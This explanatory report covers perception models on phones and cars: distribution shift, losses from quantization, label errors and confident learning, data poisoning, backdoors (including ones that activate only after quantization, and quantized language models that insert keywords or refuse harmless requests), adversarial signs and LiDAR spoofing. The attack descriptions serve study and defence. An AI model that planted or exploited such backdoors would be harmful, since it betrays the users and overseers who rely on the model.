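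In *LAION-Mobile*, the false-alarm rates of ten of the twelve detectors varied by less than 8 percentage points between light levels. The other two were AIDE, whose rate was 24.6 points higher in very low light, and NPR, whose rate was 12 points higher. A phone app built on AIDE would wrongly flag a much larger share of real photographs taken at night than of those taken by day, but it might look acceptable in a test made up mostly of daytime pictures.

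The same road marking can mean different things in different countries, so driving a car in a new country can expose its model to concept drift. In the United States, a yellow line down the middle of a road separates traffic moving in opposite directions, but in Germany, yellow markings usually mean roadworks and override the white ones. A lane model trained in America could detect every yellow line in Germany and still choose the wrong lane. A better camera wouldn't help, because the model would be misinterpreting lines it already detects.

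Seasons mostly change how things look. At midday in Berlin, a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow about 1 metre long in June and 7 metres long in December. Snow can be a bigger problem because it hides lane markings. BEVFormer lost most of its score in the earlier test with simulated snow, but that snow was only drawn onto recorded images. A real winter also brings salt, bare trees and people in bulky coats.

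Some of these changes reduce accuracy much more than others. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested how well 26 models counted people in photographs of crowds after applying 23 simulated changes to the images. Haze raised the average counting error by 84%, while cast shadows raised it by only 11.5%. Haze may do so much harm because counting a crowd depends on finding small, faint figures. Detecting one pedestrian from a moving car is a different task, but it depends on this too.

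### Do compressed models lose more?

Developers shrink models for phones and cars mainly through quantization and pruning, which removes weights. If a smaller model performs worse on unfamiliar inputs, testing it only on familiar ones will not reveal the problem.

There is a theoretical reason to expect some loss. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) proves for linear models that quantization increases the squared error on shifted inputs in proportion to 1/2²ⁿ, where n is the number of bits. A simple version of the argument treats rounding as a random error in each weight. If the rounding step is Δ, each error has a variance of about Δ²/12, so the expected squared error grows by

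(Δ²/12) × (x₁² + x₂² + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the input values. Each extra bit halves Δ, so going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies this added error by 2⁸ = 256. But the formula applies to familiar inputs as well. It gives a larger penalty under shift only if the shifted inputs have larger values, and real networks are not linear, so the question needs measurements.

Reducing a model's numerical precision can lower its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images even when its accuracy on familiar ones is unchanged. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues trained image classifiers on some styles of picture and tested them on sketches, a style not included in the training data. When they reduced the precision of one model, DeiT-small, to 4 bits, its accuracy stayed at 96.4% on the familiar styles but fell from 68.6% to 64.6% on sketches. Their published tables concentrate on difficult cases, so the typical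 loss may be smaller.

Hasan and Peng found that storing models at 8 bits had no consistent effect on how much the simulated changes raised their error. The relative increase was smaller for the 8-bit version than for the full-size one in 60 of 104 comparisons and larger in the other 44, a split that could easily be chance. Individual models could still change a lot. On one set of photographs, 8-bit storage barely changed the error of MCNN, the smallest model, on unaltered images (about 18 people per image), but raised its error on altered images from 41.9 to 52.4. On another set, 8-bit storage slightly reduced MCNN's error on altered images.

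*LoopQ* (2026) tested robot-control models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Changes in viewpoint, lighting and other conditions lowered one model's success rate by 9 to 17 percentage points and another's by 40 to 44. General-purpose quantization to 8 or 4 bits caused no measurable further loss in two of the three models, but a method designed for such robots lowered success by another 10.8 points when the viewpoint changed. In these tests, the choice of quantization method mattered more than the number of bits, and the changed conditions usually did more harm than quantization.

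*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that match images with text, suggests why compressing a model by rounding its numbers can both help and hurt. Rounding hardly affects strong signals inside a network but can erase weak ones. For example, rounding to the nearest 0.1 changes 3.02 to 3.0 and 0.04 to 0. The model may improve if the weak signal was noise, but if it was the detail that distinguishes a wolf from a dog, the model may rely on the snow behind the animal instead.

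The results fit this explanation. The 8-bit models gained 8.9% in relative accuracy on artificially damaged images but lost a little accuracy on natural changes such as drawings and unusual examples. The gain calls for some caution because the comparison included only 8-bit models that had lost less than 2% on ordinary images.

The loss was largest when the background was misleading. Bouguerra and colleagues compared accuracy on animals in front of common and uncommon backgrounds, and divided the difference by the accuracy on common ones. Simple quantization widened this gap by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. For example, a model that scores 80% on common backgrounds and 60% on uncommon ones has a gap of 20/80 = 25%. If the gap grows by 12.5 points to 37.5% and the first score stays at 80%, the second falls to 50%. A pedestrian on a motorway might be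 a similar case for a car, since people are rarely seen there. A method that rotates the network's internal values before rounding them avoided the loss at 8 bits, but not with 4-bit weights.

### Which speakers lose accuracy?

Compressing a speech recognition model can harm some groups of speakers more than others, which an average error rate can hide. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers. Reducing the smallest Whisper model to 4 bits significantly changed the error rate for all seven accents in one dataset with one method, and for five with another. Across the tests, the damage was concentrated in groups whose speech the models already recognised less well.

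Small margins may explain this. Suppose the recogniser scores the correct word 3.0 points above the next-best word for a familiar accent, but only 0.2 points above it for an unfamiliar one. A rounding error of 0.3 points can then change the result only for the unfamiliar accent. Some accents also make certain words harder to tell apart. In parts of the southern United States, "pin" and "pen" sound the same, so the recogniser has to use context to choose between them.

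The same paper converts errors into correction time, at five seconds per error. If a recogniser makes 10 errors per minute for one group and 16 for another, the second group spends 30 seconds more on corrections for every minute of speech. In the paper's most extreme case, removing half the weights of a large Whisper model increased the gap between Black and Asian speakers in an American dataset by 111%.

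Compressing a speech model can widen or narrow gaps in performance between groups of speakers. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, cites work from 2023 on models that listen for a spoken command on the device itself, which found that pruning more than half of their weights could sharply widen the gap between women and men. It also cites a speech study in which one form of pruning consistently reduced bias. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) considers the question open, though it cites two comparisons on language models that found pruning riskier than quantization. A developer therefore has to test the compressed model on each group of speakers, because results for the original don't carry over reliably.

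### Why one average says little about a particular device

An average test score depends on the mix of conditions in the test, and no car or phone is likely to be used in exactly that mix. The table shows the detector from the fog example alongside a hypothetical compressed version that is just as accurate in clear weather but correct on only 50% of foggy frames.

| Share of foggy frames | Full-size model | Compressed model |
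|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.65% | 94.55% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| 40% | 81% | 77% |
| 100% | 60% | 50% |

When 1% of test frames are foggy, the full-size model and the smaller one score almost the same. On a drive through thick fog, their scores differ by ten points, and the driver depends on how the model performs in those conditions (last row of the table). Pittorino and Roveri argue that the risk for edge devices lies mainly in such short, rare periods. Even the full-size model makes nearly half its errors in fog when only 10% of frames are foggy.

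A larger test helps only if it contains enough examples of the rare condition. If 1% of 1,000 test frames are foggy, the test has only ten foggy frames, and a 60% score on them has a standard error of about 15 points. To tell 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence, a developer who tests each model on separate frames needs about 200 foggy frames per model, or 20,000 frames in total per model if 1% are foggy. Collecting foggy frames on purpose takes much less effort, but the developer must first identify fog as a condition to test.

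The best model on average may also be the wrong choice for a particular place. In Hasan and Peng's test, the model with the lowest error on clean photographs differed from the one with the lowest error on altered photographs in three of the four datasets. Whether sparse or dense scenes appear more affected depends on how error is measured. The alterations added about 5 people to the counting error in the sparsest scenes and 32 in the densest, but relative to crowd size, the increase was twice as large in the sparsest scenes.

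Separate scores for each condition would be more useful than a single overall score, because a car maker could weight them by the weather where it sells its cars. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten phone models, five light levels and eight ways of holding the phone make 400 combinations, which would require 80,000 labelled examples at 200 each. Developers have to choose which combinations to test, and some users will own phones or live in places that the tests don't cover.

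## How do defects in the training data reach the device?

A mistake in the training data can affect every car that runs the resulting model, while a worn camera affects only the car it is in. Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so the model learns any mistake that recurs in the labels. The developer then copies these weights to every device. Such mistakes are often accidental, but an attacker with access to the training data can also plant them.

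### Wrong labels and missing ones

Even the datasets that researchers use to compare models contain many errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Five people then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them if a dataset had too many. The researchers estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in each dataset were wrong. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, people confirmed errors in 2,916 of 50,000 images, or 5.8%. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged.

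In driving datasets, the larger problem is unlabelled objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four datasets, including KITTI. Annotators drew a box around every object they could find, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348, but by only 5% in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes.

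The number of these differences that count as errors depends heavily on the rule used. The table gives the errors in KITTI as a percentage of its original labels.

| Type of error | All objects, agreement of at least 50% | Objects at least 40 pixels tall, agreement of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| Badly placed box | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% |

The first column overstates the mistakes, because KITTI's creators deliberately left some crowded or distant regions unlabelled. But the second column leaves out objects that matter. In KITTI's images, a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall is 40 pixels tall at about 32 metres. A driver at 50 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier fog example.

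*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians alone, found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. KITTI also has labels that shouldn't be there. *AutoVDC* (2025) found 39 wrong labels in its test images. Some were boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera, and a camera model can't learn anything useful from those boxes.

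Commercial labelling doesn't prevent such errors. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. In one scene, a truck within 25 metres of the car had no label. Their program, Fixy, learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each kind of object. If a model detects an unlabelled, truck-sized object that moves plausibly from frame to frame, Fixy puts it near the top of a list for a person to check. Fixy found up to 75% of the errors in the team's tests, including one that an internal audit had missed.

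Models seem to learn to miss the objects that annotators leave unlabeled. YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels but only 26.7 against the new ones. The added objects are often small and hard to detect, which could explain the drop, but Grounding DINO's score rose from 29.2 to 39.4. That model finds objects from text descriptions and wasn't trained specifically on KITTI. Its score apparently rose because it no longer lost points for detecting real objects that the original labels had left out.

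### Missing conditions and missing sensors

A dataset can have perfect labels and still lack whole categories of images. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), people who work on perception systems report that daylight and clear weather are over-represented. Developers can count the images for each condition and collect more of the rare ones, but only if somebody recorded the conditions. The same people report missing attributes, such as whether an object is partly hidden, and missing calibration data.

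Training data from a single sensor model causes a similar gap, as with the photo model described earlier, which was trained only on photos from OPPO phones. Developers won't notice the gap if all their test images come from the camera used for training.

Combining training data from two cameras can also cause errors. Suppose one test car drives only in cities and another, with a different camera, only on motorways. Pedestrians appear in 20% of the first car's frames and 1% of the second's. The model may learn to treat the second camera's colours as evidence against a pedestrian being present, and continue to do so when a customer's car with that camera drives in a city.

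To prevent this, a developer can store the sensor's model, age and calibration with every image, then test each camera in each setting. Age is the hardest to cover because no ten-year-old units of a new camera exist when it goes on sale, so its first training set can only contain images from new or artificially aged units.

### Finding likely errors with confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive. Labelling nuScenes took about 7,937 hours and cost $100,000, according to *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024). The careful method in the KITTI pedestrian study took people almost four minutes per box. At that rate, 7,937 hours would cover about 125,000 boxes, less than a tenth of the roughly 1.4 million in nuScenes. Developers therefore use software to choose which labels people should check.

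Confident learning is one such method, and the 2021 audit used it to flag suspicious labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from the idea that a label is suspicious if a model that has never seen it confidently predicts something else. Suppose annotators have labelled 600 image regions "pedestrian" and 200 "cyclist". The method then works as follows:

1. Split the images into four parts, train a model on three of them and apply it to the fourth. Repeat this until every image has predictions from a model that did not train on it.
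2. For each class, average the model's probability for that class over all images with that label. This average becomes the threshold for the class. Say it is 0.9 for pedestrians and 0.6 for cyclists.
3. Compare each image's probabilities with the thresholds. An image labelled "pedestrian" with probabilities of 0.35 for pedestrian and 0.65 for cyclist reaches only the cyclist threshold, so it counts as a likely cyclist. If an image reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins. If it reaches none, leave it out.
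4. Enter the results in a table of counts.

| Label in the dataset | Likely a pedestrian | Likely a cyclist | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (600 images) | 460 | 40 | 100 |
| Cyclist (200 images) | 16 | 144 | 40 |

5. Scale the counts up to include the images left out. Of the 500 "pedestrian" images in the table, 40 are likely cyclists, which is 8%, and 8% of 600 is 48. By the same calculation, 10% of the 200 "cyclist" labels, or 20, are wrong. The estimate is 68 wrong labels out of 800, or 8.5%.
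6. Remove the suspicious images or have people check them, starting with those where the given label's probability is furthest below the best alternative.

If the developer removes the images, cyclists become too rare in the training data. By the estimate above, the dataset has 228 real cyclists, but only 180 are labeled correctly. The developer can compensate by giving each remaining cyclist 228/180 ≈ 1.27 times the usual weight in training.

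The separate thresholds correct for a model being more confident about some classes than others. For example, a model might give an image labelled "cyclist" a probability of 0.55 for pedestrian and 0.45 for cyclist. A method that picked the more probable class would treat the label as wrong. Confident learning does not count the label as an error, because 0.55 is low for a model that usually gives pedestrians 0.9.

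Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Driving images probably violate this, because annotators are more likely to mislabel a small, dark figure than a large, bright one. The method also misses consistent errors. If annotators label every person on an e-scooter "pedestrian", the model learns to do the same, so its predictions agree with the labels. Nor can the method find objects that annotators failed to label, because its table includes only labelled objects.

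Many flagged labels turn out to be correct. In the 2021 audit, people confirmed an average of 51% of flagged labels as errors, but only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised. Automatically deleting flagged images could therefore remove unusual but correctly labelled examples that are especially important for training, such as a pedestrian in fog.

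Methods built for object detection find missing boxes, but not reliably. In the KITTI pedestrian study, even the best ones missed up to 66% of the errors. Penquitt and colleagues tested three specialised methods on real errors in 2026, and a simple alternative did better on all four datasets. It takes the detections that match no label and checks the most confident ones first. On KITTI, this found 62% of the errors, and 57% of the cases it flagged were real errors. The specialised methods had looked better in earlier tests with artificial errors.

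Relabelling can also make a dataset worse. Penquitt and colleagues warn that low-quality corrections may introduce more errors than they fix. People also tend to accept a suggested label when they are unsure, which is a risk whenever software makes the suggestion.

### When cars supply the next training set

Developers often retrain their models on data from the vehicles that already use them. Kang and colleagues describe a cycle in which cars encounter new situations, outside companies label recordings of them, and engineers retrain the model and return it to the cars. To save money, a developer can let a model produce some of the labels. The current model's errors can then become labels in the next model's training data.

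An ageing sensor can introduce errors into the training data. A car with a tilted camera, as in the earlier example, misjudges how far away pedestrians are. If software uses the car's estimate as the label, the next model learns the wrong distance for such images. A label from a correctly aligned LiDAR would not repeat the error.

A simple calculation shows how much the share of automatic labels matters. Suppose human labels miss 2% of pedestrians, and automatic labels miss as many as the current model does. Each new model misses the share that its labels miss, plus 3 percentage points of its own. If a is the share of automatic labels and m the current miss rate in per cent, the next miss rate is

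3 + a × m + (1 − a) × 2

The model misses 5% when humans provide all the labels. The miss rate settles at 8% when half the labels are automatic, and climbs towards 32% over many rounds when 90% are automatic. These numbers are invented, and real models may do better because they can average out random labelling errors. Averaging doesn't help if the error repeats, such as when haze on old lenses hides the same kind of faint, distant figure in every recording.

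Evidence supports parts of this process. The KITTI scores suggest that models learn omissions, and developers in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* report that annotation errors recur in later versions because nobody feeds the corrections back. But none of these studies followed an error from an ageing sensor through automatic labels into a whole fleet, so the full chain is still an inference. Car makers could test it by training one model with data from their oldest cars and one without, then comparing the two on human-labelled images.

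Such a human-labelled test set is also the main defence, provided no automatic labels get into it. It has to include images from old sensors, or it will miss the errors those sensors cause. Face unlock on iPhones avoids part of the problem by using the passcode as a label.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Attackers may poison training data to make a model worse or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

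Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* why ordinary testing can miss a backdoor. Many companies pay others to train their models, and a dishonest supplier could return one that scores very well on the customer's own test images but fails on inputs the supplier chose. In one demonstration, a model for US street signs classified a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign. Tests on images without that sticker would not detect the backdoor.

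Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested a backdoor on real vehicles. They assumed the attacker works for an outside labelling company and can change a few images but cannot control training. The trigger was two traffic cones, one upright and one lying down, in a particular position beside the lane. The team had not found this arrangement in common traffic datasets, so it was unlikely to occur by chance.

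The error is the angle between the correct direction of travel and the one that followed from the detected lane. For four lane-detection models with the backdoor, the average error was between 0.5 and 2.7 degrees on ordinary images, about the same as without the backdoor. With the cones in view, it was between 18.5 and 25.7 degrees. A car that follows a line 23 degrees off course for 10 metres ends up 3.9 metres to the side, more than the width of a lane. Changing 20 of the 3,626 training images, or 0.6%, was enough to cause errors of 16 to 25 degrees.

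On the road, a small driverless vehicle with the backdoor mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees. The measurements used only 50 images with the trigger for each model, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

In a second version of the attack, the altered images looked normal and had labels that matched what a person would see. They changed only when the training software shrank them to the model's input size. This version caused errors of 21 to 35 degrees. An auditor who checks only the original files would miss the attack, so audits should also cover the resized images. Han and colleagues think such checks are unlikely in practice, because resizing usually happens automatically inside the training software.

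Dirt can also trigger a backdoor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, designed one that responds to mud spots of various shapes on the road or the lens. Ordinary mud might then set it off with no attacker nearby, and an investigator who found a dirty lens after a crash could easily blame the dirt alone.

Standard defences worked poorly in the 2022 tests. Two well-known detection tools look for suspicious classes, so they are poorly suited to a lane model, which outputs lines. Another defence removes the parts of a network that are least active on ordinary images. Removing a few of these parts left the backdoor intact, and removing more of them impaired normal lane detection.

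Developers can also keep provenance records, which list where each image came from, which sensor recorded it, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. If a labelling company turns out to be dishonest, the developer can remove everything it supplied and retrain the model. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, discuss shared ledgers that make later changes to such records visible but add computation and delay. These records can prove that a label hasn't changed since the company signed it, but not that the label was correct.

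### Why a backdoor can appear only after quantization

Some backdoors have no effect in the original model but start working when a developer quantizes it for a phone. The table shows how such a model behaves.

| | Ordinary image | Image with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original 32-bit model | Correct | Correct |
| Quantized model | Correct | The attacker's chosen answer |

Testing the original covers only the first row, where everything is correct. A tester could even know the trigger and still find nothing.

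The cause is rounding. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10.8 and 11.2, which both become 11. In an ordinary model, some rounding errors raise the score for an answer and others lower it, so they mostly cancel out. An attacker who controls training can arrange the weights so that the errors add up when the trigger is present.

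Suppose 400 weights affect an answer's score and rounding changes each contribution by 0.002. If the changes randomly raise or lower the score, the total change is typically about √400 × 0.002 = 0.04. If they all raise the score, it is 400 × 0.002 = 0.8. An answer that trails by 0.5 in the original model would win only in the second case.

Ma and colleagues tested this with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and other small devices, and with PyTorch Mobile. The original models showed no backdoor effect, but after standard conversion to 8 bits, the trigger worked almost every time. Google's team confirmed that adjusting the toolkit would not solve the problem, because the problem comes from rounding finished models in general.

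Other teams found the same pattern. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the trigger succeeded in 9–29% of cases in the original CIFAR-10 models and in 96–100% after 4-bit quantization. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) repeated the attack and reached a success rate above 90% at 8 bits. These experiments used small images, so they show that the attack is possible but not how well it would work against a car's detector. Researchers have since extended the attack to language models, which phones increasingly run. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) describes quantized models that insert an attacker's keywords into their answers or refuse harmless requests.

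Developers may convert one model into many versions for different chips, so testing only the original takes less work than testing every version. Researchers have also mostly overlooked the converted versions. According to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), the great majority of tests of backdoor defences use full-precision models.

Testing the exact model that ships is therefore necessary, but it may not be enough, because the tester usually doesn't know the trigger. Ma and colleagues tried four detection tools. All four missed the backdoor in the original models, and two also missed it in the quantized ones.

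A developer can also disturb the rounding before conversion. Ma and colleagues found that adding random noise to the original weights can remove the backdoor. Yang and colleagues use a more targeted correction. If W is the original weights and Q(W) the quantized ones, they calculate

W′ = W − α × (Q(W) − W)

and quantize W′ instead. A weight of 10.8 normally rounds up to 11, a change of +0.2. With α = 2, the corrected weight is 10.4, which rounds down to 10. Enough such reversals break the pattern that the attacker relied on.

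In their tests on image classifiers, this reduced the attack's success to nearly zero while accuracy stayed high. The choice of α is a weak point. When examples of the trigger are available, their procedure picks the value that best suppresses the attack, but a real developer would normally have no examples and could check only that accuracy stays high. The method also doesn't remove ordinary backdoors, and it doesn't apply if the attacker has tampered with the quantization software itself.

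### Poisoning a model that phones train together

In federated learning, phones train a shared model without uploading their owners' data. A server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes, updates the model and starts another round. Mobile keyboards were among the first uses.

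Keeping the training data on the phones protects privacy, but it also means the server can't check that data. An attacker with a few phones can feed them false examples, and one who controls a phone completely can also alter the model updates it sends. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security for AI on edge devices, cites an experiment in which a single compromised participant poisoned the shared model in one round. Other targets need more participants or more rounds.

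One phone can have a large effect when the server averages the changes it receives. Suppose 99 phones each raise a weight by 0.01 and one sends a change of −2. The average is (99 × 0.01 − 2)/100 ≈ −0.01, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. The median is still 0.01. Using the median is one form of robust aggregation, which limits the influence of extreme values.

Robust aggregation can also exclude honest users. Suppose 5 phones in 100 belong to people with a rare accent and send a change of 0.2, while the other 95 send zero. The median change is zero, so the model learns nothing from the five. A phone with a worn microphone may send unusual changes too. Sen and Dasgupta point out that a server can't easily tell such natural differences from an attack. Attackers can keep their changes within the normal range, and Wingarz and colleagues report successful poisoning even against robust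 aggregation.

Privacy protection makes inspection harder still. With secure aggregation, each phone masks its changes with numbers that cancel out in the total. For example, if two phones have changes of 3 and 5, the first can add 7 and the second subtract 7. The server receives 10 and −2, which still add up to 8, but it can't recover either original value. It therefore can't check whether one of them was extreme or take a simple median.

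Some systems check a phone's software before letting it take part, which can exclude phones that run altered training programs. However, unaltered software can still learn from false examples. A poisoned model slowly recovers once the attack stops, because legitimate changes outweigh the harmful ones. But if the developer releases a version before the model recovers, phones that install it keep the defect until the next update. The developer should therefore test each version before release, although these tests have the same limits as tests for any other backdoor.

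## How can attackers mislead or steal the model?

Poisoning needs access to the training data or to phones that take part in training. An attacker without that access can still target the finished device by changing the scene, interfering with the sensor or getting hold of the model file. The table compares these attacks, with rough judgements of cost.

| Attack | Goal | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
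| Printed pattern on a sign | Hide a real sign or create a false one | The sign, and a similar model to practise on | Low, apart from the skill to design it |
| Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR | Erase real objects or add false ones | A clear line of sight to the car | High for a moving car |
| Radio interference or sound | Disturb a sensor's readings | A position near the device | Varies with distance and shielding |
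| Copying a model from an app | Steal the developer's work or plan another attack | A copy of the app | Low with automated tools |
| Altering a stored model | Make it misbehave on cue | Control of the device, or a victim who installs an altered app | Low to make, harder to deliver |

### Printed patterns on signs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misread it. In the earlier example of a unit that adds up 10,000 pixel values, random changes of 2 brightness levels typically shift the sum by √10,000 × 2 = 200. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all shift the sum the same way, for a total of 10,000 × 2 = 20,000, or 100 times as much.

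On a road, the attacker has to change the sign because they can't edit the camera's image. The pattern they add must work at many sizes as the car approaches. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a sign 75 centimetres across is about 25 pixels wide at 50 metres and 125 at 10 metres. Fine detail disappears at the longer distance, so physical patterns tend to be coarse and easy to see, though a passer-by may take them for graffiti.

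The attacker usually doesn't have the car's model. A common solution is to design a pattern that fools a public model that does the same job, and hope that it also fools the car. Researchers call this a transfer attack. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success of this kind against a commercial car, using altered speed-limit signs. It did not establish how many other cars the method would fool.

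### Why did the attacks fail on most commercial cars?

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this on four 2023 or 2024 car models from well-known brands. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs and designed each on two public AI models, which gave six versions. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, so there were five combinations of car and sign. They tested every version on each combination, for a total of 30 tests, and drove each test three times.

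In 28 of the 30 tests, the car recognised the altered sign every time. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, the attack worked on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But one of the two successful attacks had fooled other models only 18.9% of the time in its own paper, so a laboratory score can also understate the danger to a particular car.

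This may be partly because cars store signs in memory. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are n such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, then

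P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five frames, it has a 3% chance of hiding a sign in all five and a 97% chance of creating a false sign in at least one. Successive frames look alike, so real attempts aren't independent, but memory across frames still makes hiding a sign harder and creating a false one easier. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

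But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that failed to recognise the altered stop signs had it. The team also designed the patterns on public models, and the cars probably use different models, training data and cameras.

The low success rate also may not hold in ordinary driving. The cars drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 50 km/h they would have taken 3.6 seconds and had fewer chances to detect the sign. Three drives can also miss an attack that works only sometimes. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time has a 22% chance of failing in all three. The tests on cars also covered only attacks that hide signs, although memory should make false signs more dangerous.

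### Faces and shapes

Other models have the same weakness. The 2021 survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* mentions eyeglasses designed to fool face recognition. Face ID is probably harder to fool with printed glasses than a system with only an ordinary camera, because it also measures the depth of the face, which a printed pattern hardly changes.

Adversarial examples can also use shape instead of colour, causing a model to misinterpret correct measurements from a depth sensor. The same survey describes an object that, when placed on a car's roof, hid the whole car from LiDAR detection with a success rate of 80%.

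### False echoes in LiDAR

If light arrives 200 nanoseconds after a LiDAR sends a pulse, the LiDAR records a surface 30 metres away, whether the light came from a wall or from an attacker's laser.

To place a false object precisely, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire. Pulses that the attacker sends back can't arrive sooner than an echo from the attacker's own position, so they can't create an obstacle closer than the attacker. Many newer LiDARs vary their firing times at random. If the variation covers 500 nanoseconds, points meant to form a car scatter over 75 metres.

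Erasing an object takes less precision than adding a fake one. The attacker floods the LiDAR's receiver with rapid pulses, so it records false distances instead of the real ones. This scatters the points that outlined a pedestrian, and the detector no longer finds a person.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine LiDARs, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tested one older model, the VLP-16. The team could draw chosen shapes, such as a car or a person, only on the VLP-16. Flooding the sensor with laser pulses still removed objects from newer models' view, but it had little effect on models with pulse fingerprinting, which send pulses in pairs with a varying interval and accept only echoes with the same interval.

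That defence has since become weaker. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), developed a faster flood of false pulses, some of which match the interval by chance. On three commercial LiDARs, it removed more than 96% of the points in the attacked area, even with fingerprinting.

The team also attacked a car moving at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. The original flood hid an object in at least 96% of attempts until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. The team reports that the newer flood succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. If the attack ended there, the car would still have 20 metres, or 1.2 seconds, before it had to brake. In a separate test, a car running the self-driving software Autoware.ai failed to detect an obstacle the size of an SUV and hit a mock-up of a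 parked car.

These results show that the attack is realistic but not easy. The team needed purpose-built equipment to find and follow the LiDAR, and assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. A car with radar or cameras could still detect the obstacle if its fusion software doesn't let the LiDAR data override theirs.

### Can a LiDAR recognise its own light?

One remedy is to make the fingerprint harder to match. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, designed a chip that varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the interval between them. It accepts a pair of echoes only if

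|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε

Here Δt is the interval the LiDAR set, r is the ratio of the two pulse strengths, the hats mark measured values, and τ and ε are the allowed errors. Distance weakens both echoes by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio.

Suppose ten false pairs match the interval by chance, and each has a one-in-ten chance of also matching the ratio. The LiDAR then rejects all ten in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of measurements. Without the ratio check, it would reject none. Permitting only smaller errors would exclude more false pairs, but also more slightly noisy real echoes.

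In an indoor test with a pedestrian at 40 metres, the LiDAR kept 73% of its points under attack with the new check and none without it. The researchers recorded two scans at different laser strengths and applied the check afterwards, rather than running it on the chip during the attack. They tested it only against the original flooding attack and note that an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require another defence.

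Longer fingerprints would be harder for attackers to match, but they require more laser pulses. Sato and colleagues point out in the 2025 study that doubling the pulses doubles the laser power over a given time, which may harm people's eyes. Spreading the same power over more pulses would shorten the range.

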